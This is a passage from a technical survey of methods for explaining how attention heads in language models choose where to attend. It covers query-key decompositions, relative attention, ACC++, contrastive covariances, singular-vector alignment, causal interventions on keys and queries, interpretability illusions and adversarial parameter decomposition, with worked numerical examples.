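*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* explains how to keep one fixed matrix per head. It adds an offset to each token's vector to account for the biases and transforms the vector according to its position, so that a plain product with $W_{QK}$ gives the right score. The method requires well-conditioned query and key weights, meaning their effect can be inverted without greatly magnifying small errors. The weights met this condition in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The method simplifies the algebra, but it only moves the dependence on position from the matrix to the token vectors, so the same feature has a different direction at each position.

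### The right pattern for the wrong reason

Suppose two features always occur together on ordinary text. One marks a token as a person's name, and the other marks a capital letter. When both are present, the original head adds 3 to the score for the name and 0 for the capital, while a decomposition adds 0 for the name and 3 for the capital. The table gives the scores and the resulting attention weights when two other tokens have scores of 0.

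| Features of the key token | Original score | Decomposition's score | Original weight | Decomposition's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and capital | 3 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Name only | 3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Capital only | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

Ordinary text contains only the first two cases, so the decomposition has no score error, the KL divergence between the patterns is zero, and every source token makes the correct contribution to the output. Its feature pairs also account for 100% of its scores. A lowercase "mary" in a chat message would reveal the mistake, but such tokens are too rare to affect an average much. Any other split of the 3 points between the two features would fit equally well, so training on patterns or outputs does little to favor the right one.

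Comparing attributions can expose the error even without unusual texts. Researchers would expand the original score and the decomposition's score in the same dictionary, then compare the two lists of contributions. The original's list would have 3 for the name and 0 for the capital, while the decomposition's would have 0 and 3. Lorsa reads the same residual stream as the original layer, so a dictionary of the residual stream can serve both. Researchers would still need a way to match Lorsa heads to original heads.

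The comparison works only if the dictionary separates the two features. Training an autoencoder on text where they always occur together doesn't encourage this separation, because one feature pointing along $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ reconstructs the vectors just as well with half as many active features. Both lists would then attribute 3 points to the merged feature, and the comparison would again miss the mistake. Reading the strengths from the model's weights shows how much each direction contributes, but it doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has the right directions or that their labels are correct.

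### Competition between tokens

Softmax depends only on the differences between tokens' scores, so even the largest term in a score may have no effect on the attention pattern. If a "noun" feature adds 3 to the score of every token in a list of nouns, it doesn't affect which noun the head attends to.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, deal with this by explaining a difference in place of a score. Relative attention, which their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* defines, is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens:

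$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{l \le i,\; l \ne j} s_{il} .$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so any expansion of the scores also expands $r_{ij}$ term by term. The "noun" feature's contribution becomes $3 - 3 = 0$. Relative attention is also positive whenever the token gets more than an equal share of attention, because a weight above $1/i$ means that $e^{s_{ij}}$ exceeds the average of the other exponentials, which is at least the exponential of the average score.

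A token can have high relative attention without receiving much attention. If four tokens have scores of 4, 2, −8 and −8, the second has a relative attention of 6 but gets only 12% of the attention, about half of an equal share. Lowering the last two scores to −12 raises its relative attention to 8.67 but barely changes the attention pattern. Relative attention removes any constant added to every score, but it still gives too much weight to tokens that receive almost no attention.

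### Tracing attention to earlier components

Franco and Crovella use relative attention to find which earlier parts of the model caused a head to attend to a token. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), needs neither an autoencoder nor a second run of the model.

1. A singular value decomposition splits the head's QK matrix into at most $d_{\text{head}}$ pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys: $W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k w_k^\top$. Each pair contributes $(x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(w_k \cdot x_j)$ to the score, up to the usual scaling.
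2. The method picks the smallest set of pairs whose contributions add up to the relative attention.
3. From the earlier heads, the MLPs and the token embedding, the method picks the smallest set of components that accounts for the total through the chosen directions.

A refined version, ACC++, explains the attention weight itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, treat each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate cause. If candidate $m$ adds $c_{m,l}$ to the score of token $l$, its effect on the attention to token $j$ is proportional to

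$$A_{ij}\Big(c_{m,j} - \sum_{l \le i} A_{il}\, c_{m,l}\Big) .$$

This resembles relative attention, but the average weights tokens by the attention they get, so tokens with very low scores hardly count. ACC++ averages this quantity while scaling all the scores from zero to their true values, and ranks the candidates by the result. It then removes the highest-ranked candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold, usually between 1.5 and 2.5 times an equal share of attention.

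The main test was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The average explanation graph for this task shrank from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most connections now used a single singular direction. A language model wrote short descriptions of the connections, which fitted a connection's strongest examples significantly better than random ones for 63% of connections in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test, which the researchers chose to separate signal from noise.

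A small graph may also be incomplete, because ACC++ stops once removing the causes it has found would lower the attention weight below a threshold. Suppose a head attends to one of 15 tokens because of two matches, which add 3 and 0.8 to that token's score, and the other tokens have scores of 0. The attention weight is 0.76. Removing the larger match lowers it to 0.14, which is below a threshold of 2.5 times an equal share (0.17), so ACC++ never adds the smaller match to the graph.

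The method found one behaviour with two different causes. One head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small attends to the correct name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. If it comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the head detects this mark. If it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The signals reaching the head at the query position point in partly opposite directions in the two cases. A decomposition that used either rule for both kinds of sentence would be wrong about half of them, even though the head's attention pattern would look the same.

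### Contrastive covariances

Features that occur together in ordinary text can be separated on purpose if researchers write the texts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* does this for one property at a time. For each query vector $q$, the researchers choose one key that matches the query in the property of interest, $k^+$, and one that doesn't, $k^-$, keeping everything else comparable. They then calculate

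$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big] .$$

Whatever is unrelated to the property contributes equally to both averages, so it cancels in their difference, $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in query space and key space along which queries and keys match on the property. The number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the squared norm is an estimate of how many dimensions the property occupies.

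The first test of the method used a small attention head for which the correct answer was known. The head had to find the one item out of 16 that matched a selector in two hidden properties. As long as the head had more dimensions than the two properties together, the method recovered the number of dimensions of each. It also found the right directions, since exchanging two items' coordinates along them moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head packed them into overlapping directions and the method no longer separated them. It is not known how often real heads pack properties together in this way.

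In Llama-3.1-8B, the team examined heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up one dimension. Swapping the coordinates in these five dimensions moved only some of the attention between categories, so the heads must also use something else.

Another experiment resembled the name-and-capital example. The prompts listed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. The model can find the box by the object's identity or by its position in the list, and both clues normally point to the same box. The team isolated position by always asking about the same object and shuffling the order, and isolated identity by replacing the object with another one in both the question and the list. In the heads that attended to the correct box often enough to study, position usually took up two or three dimensions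 and identity nine or ten. Changing either part moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

The team then split each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. The split depends on which part they subtract first, because any overlap between the two subspaces is counted in that part. Suppose the query is (2, 1), the key is (1, 1), order lies along (1, 0) and identity lies along (1, 1). The total score, without scaling, is 3.

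| Subtracted first | Order | Identity | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Identity | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

Both rows add up to 3, but a different clue contributes more in each. The team subtracted order first because it has fewer dimensions. In their published example, identity still contributed more, though they note that this may be because it has more dimensions. The split also showed parts of the score that favoured wrong boxes, which the softmax had hidden in the final pattern.

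The method can test only properties that someone has thought of in advance. If the researchers accidentally vary two properties together, the method will attribute the effect of one to both.

### Singular vectors

ACC and ACC++ take their directions from the weights alone, so finding them requires neither text nor a list of properties. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, had noticed that the features GPT-2 Small uses to coordinate its heads often lie along a few singular vectors. But singular vectors are always orthogonal to one another, which a model's features need not be.

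In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model that learned feature directions and an attention head at the same time. The head had to attend when one feature was present in the query and another in the key. After training, the head's top pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, 20 feature pairs mattered to the head, and all of them aligned with singular vectors. The features the head used had also become orthogonal to the rest, probably because this reduced interference.

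The team proved that the alignment is exact for a single pair when the features spread evenly in all directions. When the spread is uneven, the singular vectors align with a distorted version of the features. When the spread was nearly as uneven as the most extreme case found in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75, which is strong but allows angles of up to about 40 degrees. When a head had more features to detect than dimensions, some features shared singular vectors.

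Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the team indirectly tested whether singular vectors align with features. If they do, and only a few features cause the attention, then a few singular vectors should account for the relative attention. In Pythia-160M, on heads known to take part in indirect object identification, the number needed fell during training to between one and four. The sparsity disappeared when the team randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. Many of the largest contributions came from directions with small singular values, so a few dominant directions don't fully explain the result. However, some heads showed little sparsity.

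The count of one to four can understate how many terms matter, because it is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches or exceeds the relative attention. For example, the terms 6, 5, −4 and −3 add up to 4, and the first alone exceeds that, so the count would be one although all four matter. The team's other measure, which divides the square of the terms' average absolute value by their average square, doesn't have this problem. It equals 1 when all terms are equally large and approaches 0 when one dominates a long list. For these four terms it is 0.94, which correctly indicates no sparsity. This measure also fell during Pythia's training, which makes the finding more credible.

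The evidence for real models is still indirect. The team acknowledges that singular vectors may follow directions shared by many features, and sparse contributions alone can't show which feature a direction represents.

### Strengths from weights, contributions from text

The pair strengths $G_{ab}$ depend only on the weights, so they can be calculated for every pair in a dictionary without running the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* does this for features of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using the queries and keys of the next layer. For each query feature, it then simulates attention by applying a softmax across all key features, as if each were a separate token. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, the top ten key features receive more than 95% of its simulated attention.

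The simulation is much simpler than the model. It normalises each feature separately, whereas the model normalises the sum of the many features active on a real token. Even so, removing a query specialist from the running model changed the relevant head's attention far more than removing a comparable feature did, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161 across experiments. For features that many queries favour, the median ratios were between 9 and 37. These tests confirm that the flagged features influence attention in the right head, but not that each listed pair is responsible.

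A strong pair may contribute nothing on actual text. A pair's contribution is $f_a(x_i)\,G_{ab}\,f_b(x_j)$, where $G_{ab}$ is its strength. A pair with a strength of 0.1 and activations of 5 and 4 therefore contributes 2, while a pair with a strength of 3 contributes 0 if its features never occur in the same text. Expansions of individual scores, by contrast, include only the pairs that were active, so the attributions for the head that joins the two halves of a year did not show that it stops doing so after 1986.

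Comparing active feature pairs with weights led Luger and colleagues to question whether a head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions has many separate functions or follows one general rule. On ordinary text, the active pairs concerned multiple choice in one passage, sentiment in another and dialogue in a third, with no features in common, which suggests separate functions. However, the head's key weights map features for different kinds of relevant content close together, although these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, and its query weights do something similar. The team tentatively concluded from the weights that the head follows a single general rule.

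### What agreement between methods would show

In one case, Kamath and colleagues checked an autoencoder result without using the autoencoder. Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend when two things fit, such as "banana" and "yellow", and others attend when they clash, such as "banana" and "red". Feature interactions through $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for the first group and mostly negative for the second. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which don't depend on any dictionary, showed the same difference, so the sign of the effect is unlikely to come from the particular features the autoencoder learned, but the eigenvalues provide no evidence that the features' labels are right.

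Luger and colleagues had several kinds of evidence about the head described earlier, which attends to the item that doesn't belong. They tested it on constructed sentences and also compared its query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, without using a dictionary. The average cosine similarity was −0.47 for a country and its own cities and about zero for cities elsewhere, although countries and their own cities were positively related in the residual stream. In the passage about Zambia, the strongest feature pair joined "Ivory Coast" at the query with a Zambian feature at the key. An earlier head had copied that feature from the name of a Zambian charity onto the word "a", which explains why this head attended to such an uninformative word. These findings support each other well, but the team still couldn't explain much of what the head does with places on ordinary text,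 which shows that methods can agree about one mechanism and all miss others.

Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when they could not have made the same mistake. An autoencoder and a contrastive covariance both depend on text. If names and capitals always occur together in that text, the autoencoder will merge them into one feature and the researchers will label the covariance "capitalised names", so both methods will give the same wrong description. A singular vector is computed from the weights. If the head responds only to the name, the singular vector may point along the name feature alone, which is 45 degrees from the merged feature if the name and capitals features are orthogonal and equally strong. This disagreement would be more useful than agreement because it would show that the capitals half of the merged feature has no effect on the score.

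## Interventions on queries and keys

An attribution is a causal claim, so if a feature pair is credited with adding 3 points to an attention score, removing either feature should lower the score by 3 points. Researchers can test such claims on the running model by changing a feature only where it enters the queries or keys, then comparing the new attention and output with the decomposition's predictions. A decomposition that misdescribes routing should predict the wrong change, even if it matches the original layer on ordinary text.

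### Changing the keys but not the values

A token's residual-stream vector $x_j$ feeds both its key and its value. Deleting a feature from $x_j$ itself would change what a head copies as well as where it attends, and either could alter the model's prediction. To isolate routing, researchers edit only the copy of the vector that feeds the keys. In the notation of the previous section, removing feature $b$ gives

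$$k_j' = W_K\big(x_j - f_b(x_j)\,\phi_b\big), \qquad v_j' = v_j .$$

Leaving normalisation and rotary embeddings aside, the score and the attention weight become

$$s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = -\frac{f_b(x_j)\; q_i^\top W_K\phi_b}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij}' = \frac{A_{ij}\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - A_{ij} + A_{ij}\,e^{\Delta}} .$$

If an edit to a token's key lowers its score by 3, a weight of 0.90 falls to 0.31. The head then averages the same values with the new weights. Editing a query works the same way, except that it can change the scores of all the tokens the query reads.

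One gets Lorsa's prediction by computing its queries and keys from the edited vectors and its values from the original ones. For the paired dictionaries, one sets the feature's activation to zero on the side being edited.

The test is weaker for an expansion of the original scores. Deleting $\phi_b$ changes the scores by exactly the sum of the expansion's terms for feature $b$, so the scores will always change as predicted, apart from normalisation. The test can still show whether the change in attention affects the model's answer. To check the attribution itself, researchers need to change the property in a different way, such as by rewriting the text or using a direction from another method.

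Editing queries, keys and values separately can also show that routing matters little. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines an attention layer that helps a model combine the tokens of a word. Patching (copying internal vectors from one run of a model into another) had almost no effect on that layer when applied to queries, keys or attention patterns. The values accounted for nearly all of the effect.

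### Removing, adding and exchanging a feature

Removing a feature tests whether the head's attention depends on it. A small effect doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant, because an attention weight of 0.99 on a token only drops to 0.97 when the score falls by 1. Another feature may also be enough to keep the weight high by itself. In that case, researchers have to remove both features to see the effect of either.

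Adding the feature to a token that lacks it tests whether the feature is sufficient to attract attention. The test can fail even when the head uses the feature, because the head may also require something else or another token may still have a much higher score.

An exchange swaps the feature between two tokens. If $P$ projects onto the directions that represent the property, the new keys are

$$k_j' = k_j + P(k_l - k_j), \qquad k_l' = k_l + P(k_j - k_l).$$

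If a head selects tokens by a particular property, swapping the parts of two tokens' keys that represent this property should move the head's attention from one token to the other. The swapped parts come from real tokens in the same text, so their size is realistic, but their combination with the rest of each key may not be.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* used exchanges for the tests described in the previous section. The researchers averaged the shift in attention over 51,200 examples for the small attention head and 1,000 for each test on a language model, and compared it with the shift from random subspaces of the same dimension. In the box experiment, they tested the directions for list order with questions about objects they had not used to find those directions, so the directions did not depend on one particular object. The averages show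 that the subspaces influence attention, but the study did not predict the size of each shift.

### Scoring the predictions

A fidelity score should compare predicted and observed changes over many interventions. Let $\Delta A_m$ be the list of changes that intervention $m$ causes in a query's attention weights, and $\Delta\hat A_m$ the changes that the decomposition predicts. One suitable score is

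$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \|\Delta\hat A_m - \Delta A_m\|^2}{\sum_m \|\Delta A_m\|^2}.$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no change every time scores 0. The correlation between the predicted and true changes would be a more lenient measure. A decomposition that always predicts half the true change has a correlation of 1, but its $R$ is 0.75.

In the earlier example of a name that always has a capital letter, the decomposition scores poorly because it attributes the head's attention to the wrong feature. Removing the name feature lowers the original head's weight on the token by 0.58, but the decomposition predicts no change. Removing the capital feature leaves the original head's weight unchanged, but the decomposition predicts a fall of 0.58. Over these two interventions $R$ is −1, even though the attention patterns matched perfectly before the edits.

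If researchers edit only the features that a decomposition includes as causes, they can't discover causes that it omits. A fair sample would also include other features active on the same tokens. The edits should come from a dictionary or a set of contrasting texts that was not used to train the decomposition, since a shared dictionary might merge distinct properties, such as a name and a capital, into one feature.

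For Lorsa, the contribution from each source token can replace attention weights. One would edit the keys of both layers, keep their values fixed, and compare how these contributions change. He and colleagues ran causal tests that remove the outputs of Lorsa heads. These tests show which heads matter for a task, but not whether those heads attend for the right reason.

### Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku

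Kamath and colleagues (2025) performed the most detailed interventions on queries and keys in a large production model. They began with the Aunt Sally prompt described earlier. Attributions suggested that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular.

The team chose the heads that carried the most information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". They scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features of "Sally" on the key side in those heads only. When they removed the features, the model stopped retrieving "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. These features were therefore necessary for retrieving "Sally" on this prompt, even though the heads also respond to names in general. Adding the same features to another name in the passage would have tested whether they are sufficient.

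The team had to edit 3–10% of the model's heads at once, probably because of the self-repair described earlier, so the experiment does not show that each edited head relies on the feature.

In a multiple-choice test, the team asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. They weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B. In some trials, they also injected those features into the keys of option A or C. Moving the features changed the model's answer. This is better evidence than removal alone, because damaging the heads could also make them miss the right option but would not direct them to a chosen wrong one. Each edit covered all the tokens from the content of one option to the start of the next option's content, so it doesn't show which of those tokens the heads read from.

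A query-side experiment used a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). Weakening the "opposite" features in the query made the model much less likely to answer "grand" (large), and it began to output near-synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

In the colour experiment, the model outputs "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Its concordance heads, which respond to a match, attend from "yellow" to "banana". Its discordance heads respond to a mismatch. The team weakened one "yellow" feature in the query and strengthened one "red" feature. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and even moderate steering changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

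The two opposite shifts fit the attributions and are hard to explain as general damage. But the attributions come from the same features that the team steered, so part of the agreement follows from the algebra. The change of answer is more informative, because the attributions did not guarantee that these heads would determine the answer.

The team also scaled the outputs of individual heads, which tests only what happens after a head has attended. Scaling a single concordance or discordance head could flip the answer, but changing no to yes through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing yes to no through the discordance heads. One explanation they offer is that several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and all must fit, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

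These are all case studies on single prompts chosen for their interesting behaviour. The team shows how the model's answers vary with steering strength but gives no aggregate score such as $R$. The experiments make several of the explanations credible, but they don't show how often such attributions are right.

### Unnatural activations

An intervention can create a vector that no text would produce. Suppose a key feature normally adds 0.2 to a score, which raises the token's attention weight from 0.10 to 0.12. Steering the feature to 20 times its normal activation adds 4 and raises the weight to 0.86. A researcher might conclude from this that the feature controls the head's attention, when it has little influence at its usual strength. Researchers should therefore report effects within the feature's natural range, along with those of any stronger steering.

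*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if later computations ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that the model does not normally use. The study reduced the problem in simple settings by training interventions to stay closer to natural activations, but it did not find a general way to identify the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is difficult partly because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

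### Dormant pathways

An edit can also mislead when its size is normal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units and the output are

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The network outputs $x$, and only $h_3$ carries the information. The output does not depend on $h_1$, so this unit is disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

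For an input of 1, $h = (1,0,1)$. Replacing its component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt 2$ with the corresponding component for an input of 3 gives $(2,1,1)$ and an output of $2 + 1 = 3$. This patch uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, though it looks as if it had found where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the name-retrieval task from the previous section (indirect object identification). They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. To make the model choose the wrong name, they took patches from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Figures above 100% mean the patched model preferred the wrong name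 on average.

| What the patch copied | Effect | Effect without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | |
| DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |
| Direction that most shifts attention between the names | 111.5% | 106.5% |

The MLP direction had a large effect, although copying the whole MLP activation did not help at all. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part, while the two residual-stream directions kept nearly all of theirs. The one in the last row is a query-side direction computed from the attention scores of the name mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it.

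Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection has some merit for the toy network, where a rotation of the hidden units swaps the roles of the "real" and "illusory" directions, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. In GPT-2, the distinction is less arbitrary because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

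The same illusion can easily occur with keys. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64-dimensional keys, so its key matrix maps at least 704 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to zero. A learned direction can combine a difference that has no effect on the keys with a direction that does affect them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, calculated how large the effect can be. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a token's vectors in two runs, and $a$ the gradient of the attention score with respect to that vector. To first order, copying the whole vector changes the score by $a\cdot\delta$. Copying only the part along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(a\cdot d)(d\cdot\delta)$, and the best choice of $d$ gives

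$$\tfrac12\big(a\cdot\delta + \|a\|\,\|\delta\|\big).$$

When $a$ and $\delta$ are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 4, copying the whole vector leaves the score unchanged. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between $a$ and $\delta$ raises the score by 4, which is enough to raise an attention weight from 0.10 to 0.86, as in the steering example.

The problem appears to be common. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. At 16,489 of these, patching the DAS direction changed the output significantly more than patching the whole vector. Freezing later attention patterns removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-vector patches kept 90% of their effect. Much of the excess therefore came from changes in attention that patching the whole vector did not cause.

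The training objective was largely responsible, since DAS usually rewards a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole-vector patch, their effects stayed close to it. They recommend reporting the whole-vector effect alongside that of every learned direction. For a key-side exchange, this means also swapping the complete keys of the two tokens. A random subspace is a weaker control, because nobody selected it for having a large effect.

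Intervening on part of a vector can also have more effect than intervening on the whole for legitimate reasons. If a name feature adds 3 to a score and another feature of the same token subtracts 1, exchanging the name feature alone will have more effect than exchanging the whole key. In GPT-2, patching the DAS direction in the residual stream had more effect than patching the whole vector (140.7% versus 123.6%), although other tests supported the direction. An excess is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.

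### Supervised features as a benchmark

If researchers know which properties a task depends on, they can test whether a dictionary represents those properties in the queries. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this for the name-retrieval task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They described each sentence by the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two. For each value of a property, they built a supervised feature by averaging the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average.

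To change "Mary" to "Anna", one subtracts the feature for "Mary" and adds the feature for "Anna". The team compared the model's prediction after each edit with its prediction when they patched in activations from a sentence with the desired property. For the supervised features, the two predictions matched more than 80% of the time at every stage of the circuit. These features also split the attention scores into a few large interactions, mostly ones the team expected from earlier work on the circuit.

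Autoencoder features did less well. An algorithm chose which features to exchange, so that a dictionary wouldn't score lower just for dividing the task differently. With autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences, the edits could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the non-repeated name, but they failed to change the repeated name in the queries of the name mover heads. With autoencoders trained on general web text, it often took edits to 32 or more features to have a clear effect.

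One name mover head shows how a dictionary can miss a cause of attention. The head's queries represent both names, and removing either one changed the model's preference by a similar amount. The autoencoders found clear features for many non-repeated names but for few repeated ones. The features for the non-repeated names were slightly larger, and shrinking them led the autoencoders to find more features for the repeated names. An attribution based on the original dictionary would leave much of the repeated name's influence in the error terms or assign it to other features.

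The autoencoders also split name order, which has only two values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning. These 2024 autoencoders were not carefully tuned, so their exact scores are weak evidence about how current autoencoders would perform. The method is still useful, but it requires a task whose relevant properties are already known, and the study covered only one task in one model.

### Ablations chosen to break the model

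Adversarial parameter decomposition, the weight-splitting method that Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire introduced in May 2026, builds interventions into training. At each token, a small network estimates the importance $g$ of each rank-one part of the weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the part by a mask $m$ that can take any value from $g$ to 1, so a part with $g=1$ is always fully present and one with $g=0$ can be partly or completely removed.

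An adversary uses gradient ascent to find the masks that change the model's predictions most, and training adjusts the decomposition to reduce that change. Removing all the parts deemed unimportant at once would be a weaker test, because their effects can cancel. If two parts add 2 and −2 to an attention score, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but the adversary can remove just one. The method therefore penalises explanations that omit important parts whose effects cancel.

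The team decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer model, including the query and key weights, and left out only the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and an average of 205 were active per token. One attention layer had 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, and most of them had weights in every head.

The query part behind attention to recent tokens was active on 97% of tokens. It interacts mainly with a key part that was active on almost every token, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. Removing this pair's contribution from the scores eliminated the attention to recent tokens. The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation and line breaks, which directs attention to the boundaries of phrases and sentences.

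Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key part for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", so the layer can detect phrases such as "there is". The detector is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for this behaviour, interaction strengths and example texts, is weaker than the ablation evidence for attention to recent tokens.

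The decomposition withstands only a limited attack. The table shows the KL divergence between the original and decomposed models' predictions as the adversary takes more steps. Setting all the matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.2.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, so it is unclear how many steps a faithful decomposition should withstand. The adversary also targets the model's predictions rather than its attention patterns, so it may miss routing errors that barely affect the predictions.

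The clearest demonstration uses the prompt "The princess lost", after which the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her" found six. With only these parts active, the probability rose to 0.895. With random masks on the other parts, it was 0.969, but when an adversary chose the masks, it fell below 0.0005.

None of the six parts belongs to a query or key matrix. A value part and an output part carry the information that a princess is female, but no part selects the word "princess". If every query and key part in that attention layer is off, all the scores are zero and each head attends equally to the three words. The six-part explanation therefore doesn't describe the original model's routing, even though it predicts the right word with more confidence than that model does.

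When the team searched again with the adversary included, they found an explanation with 150 parts. In this larger explanation, the model attends to "princess" through query and key parts that are active on almost every token, as part of its general tendency to attend to the previous word. The probability of "her" under adversarial masks was still 0.443, so this explanation also omits some of what the model uses.
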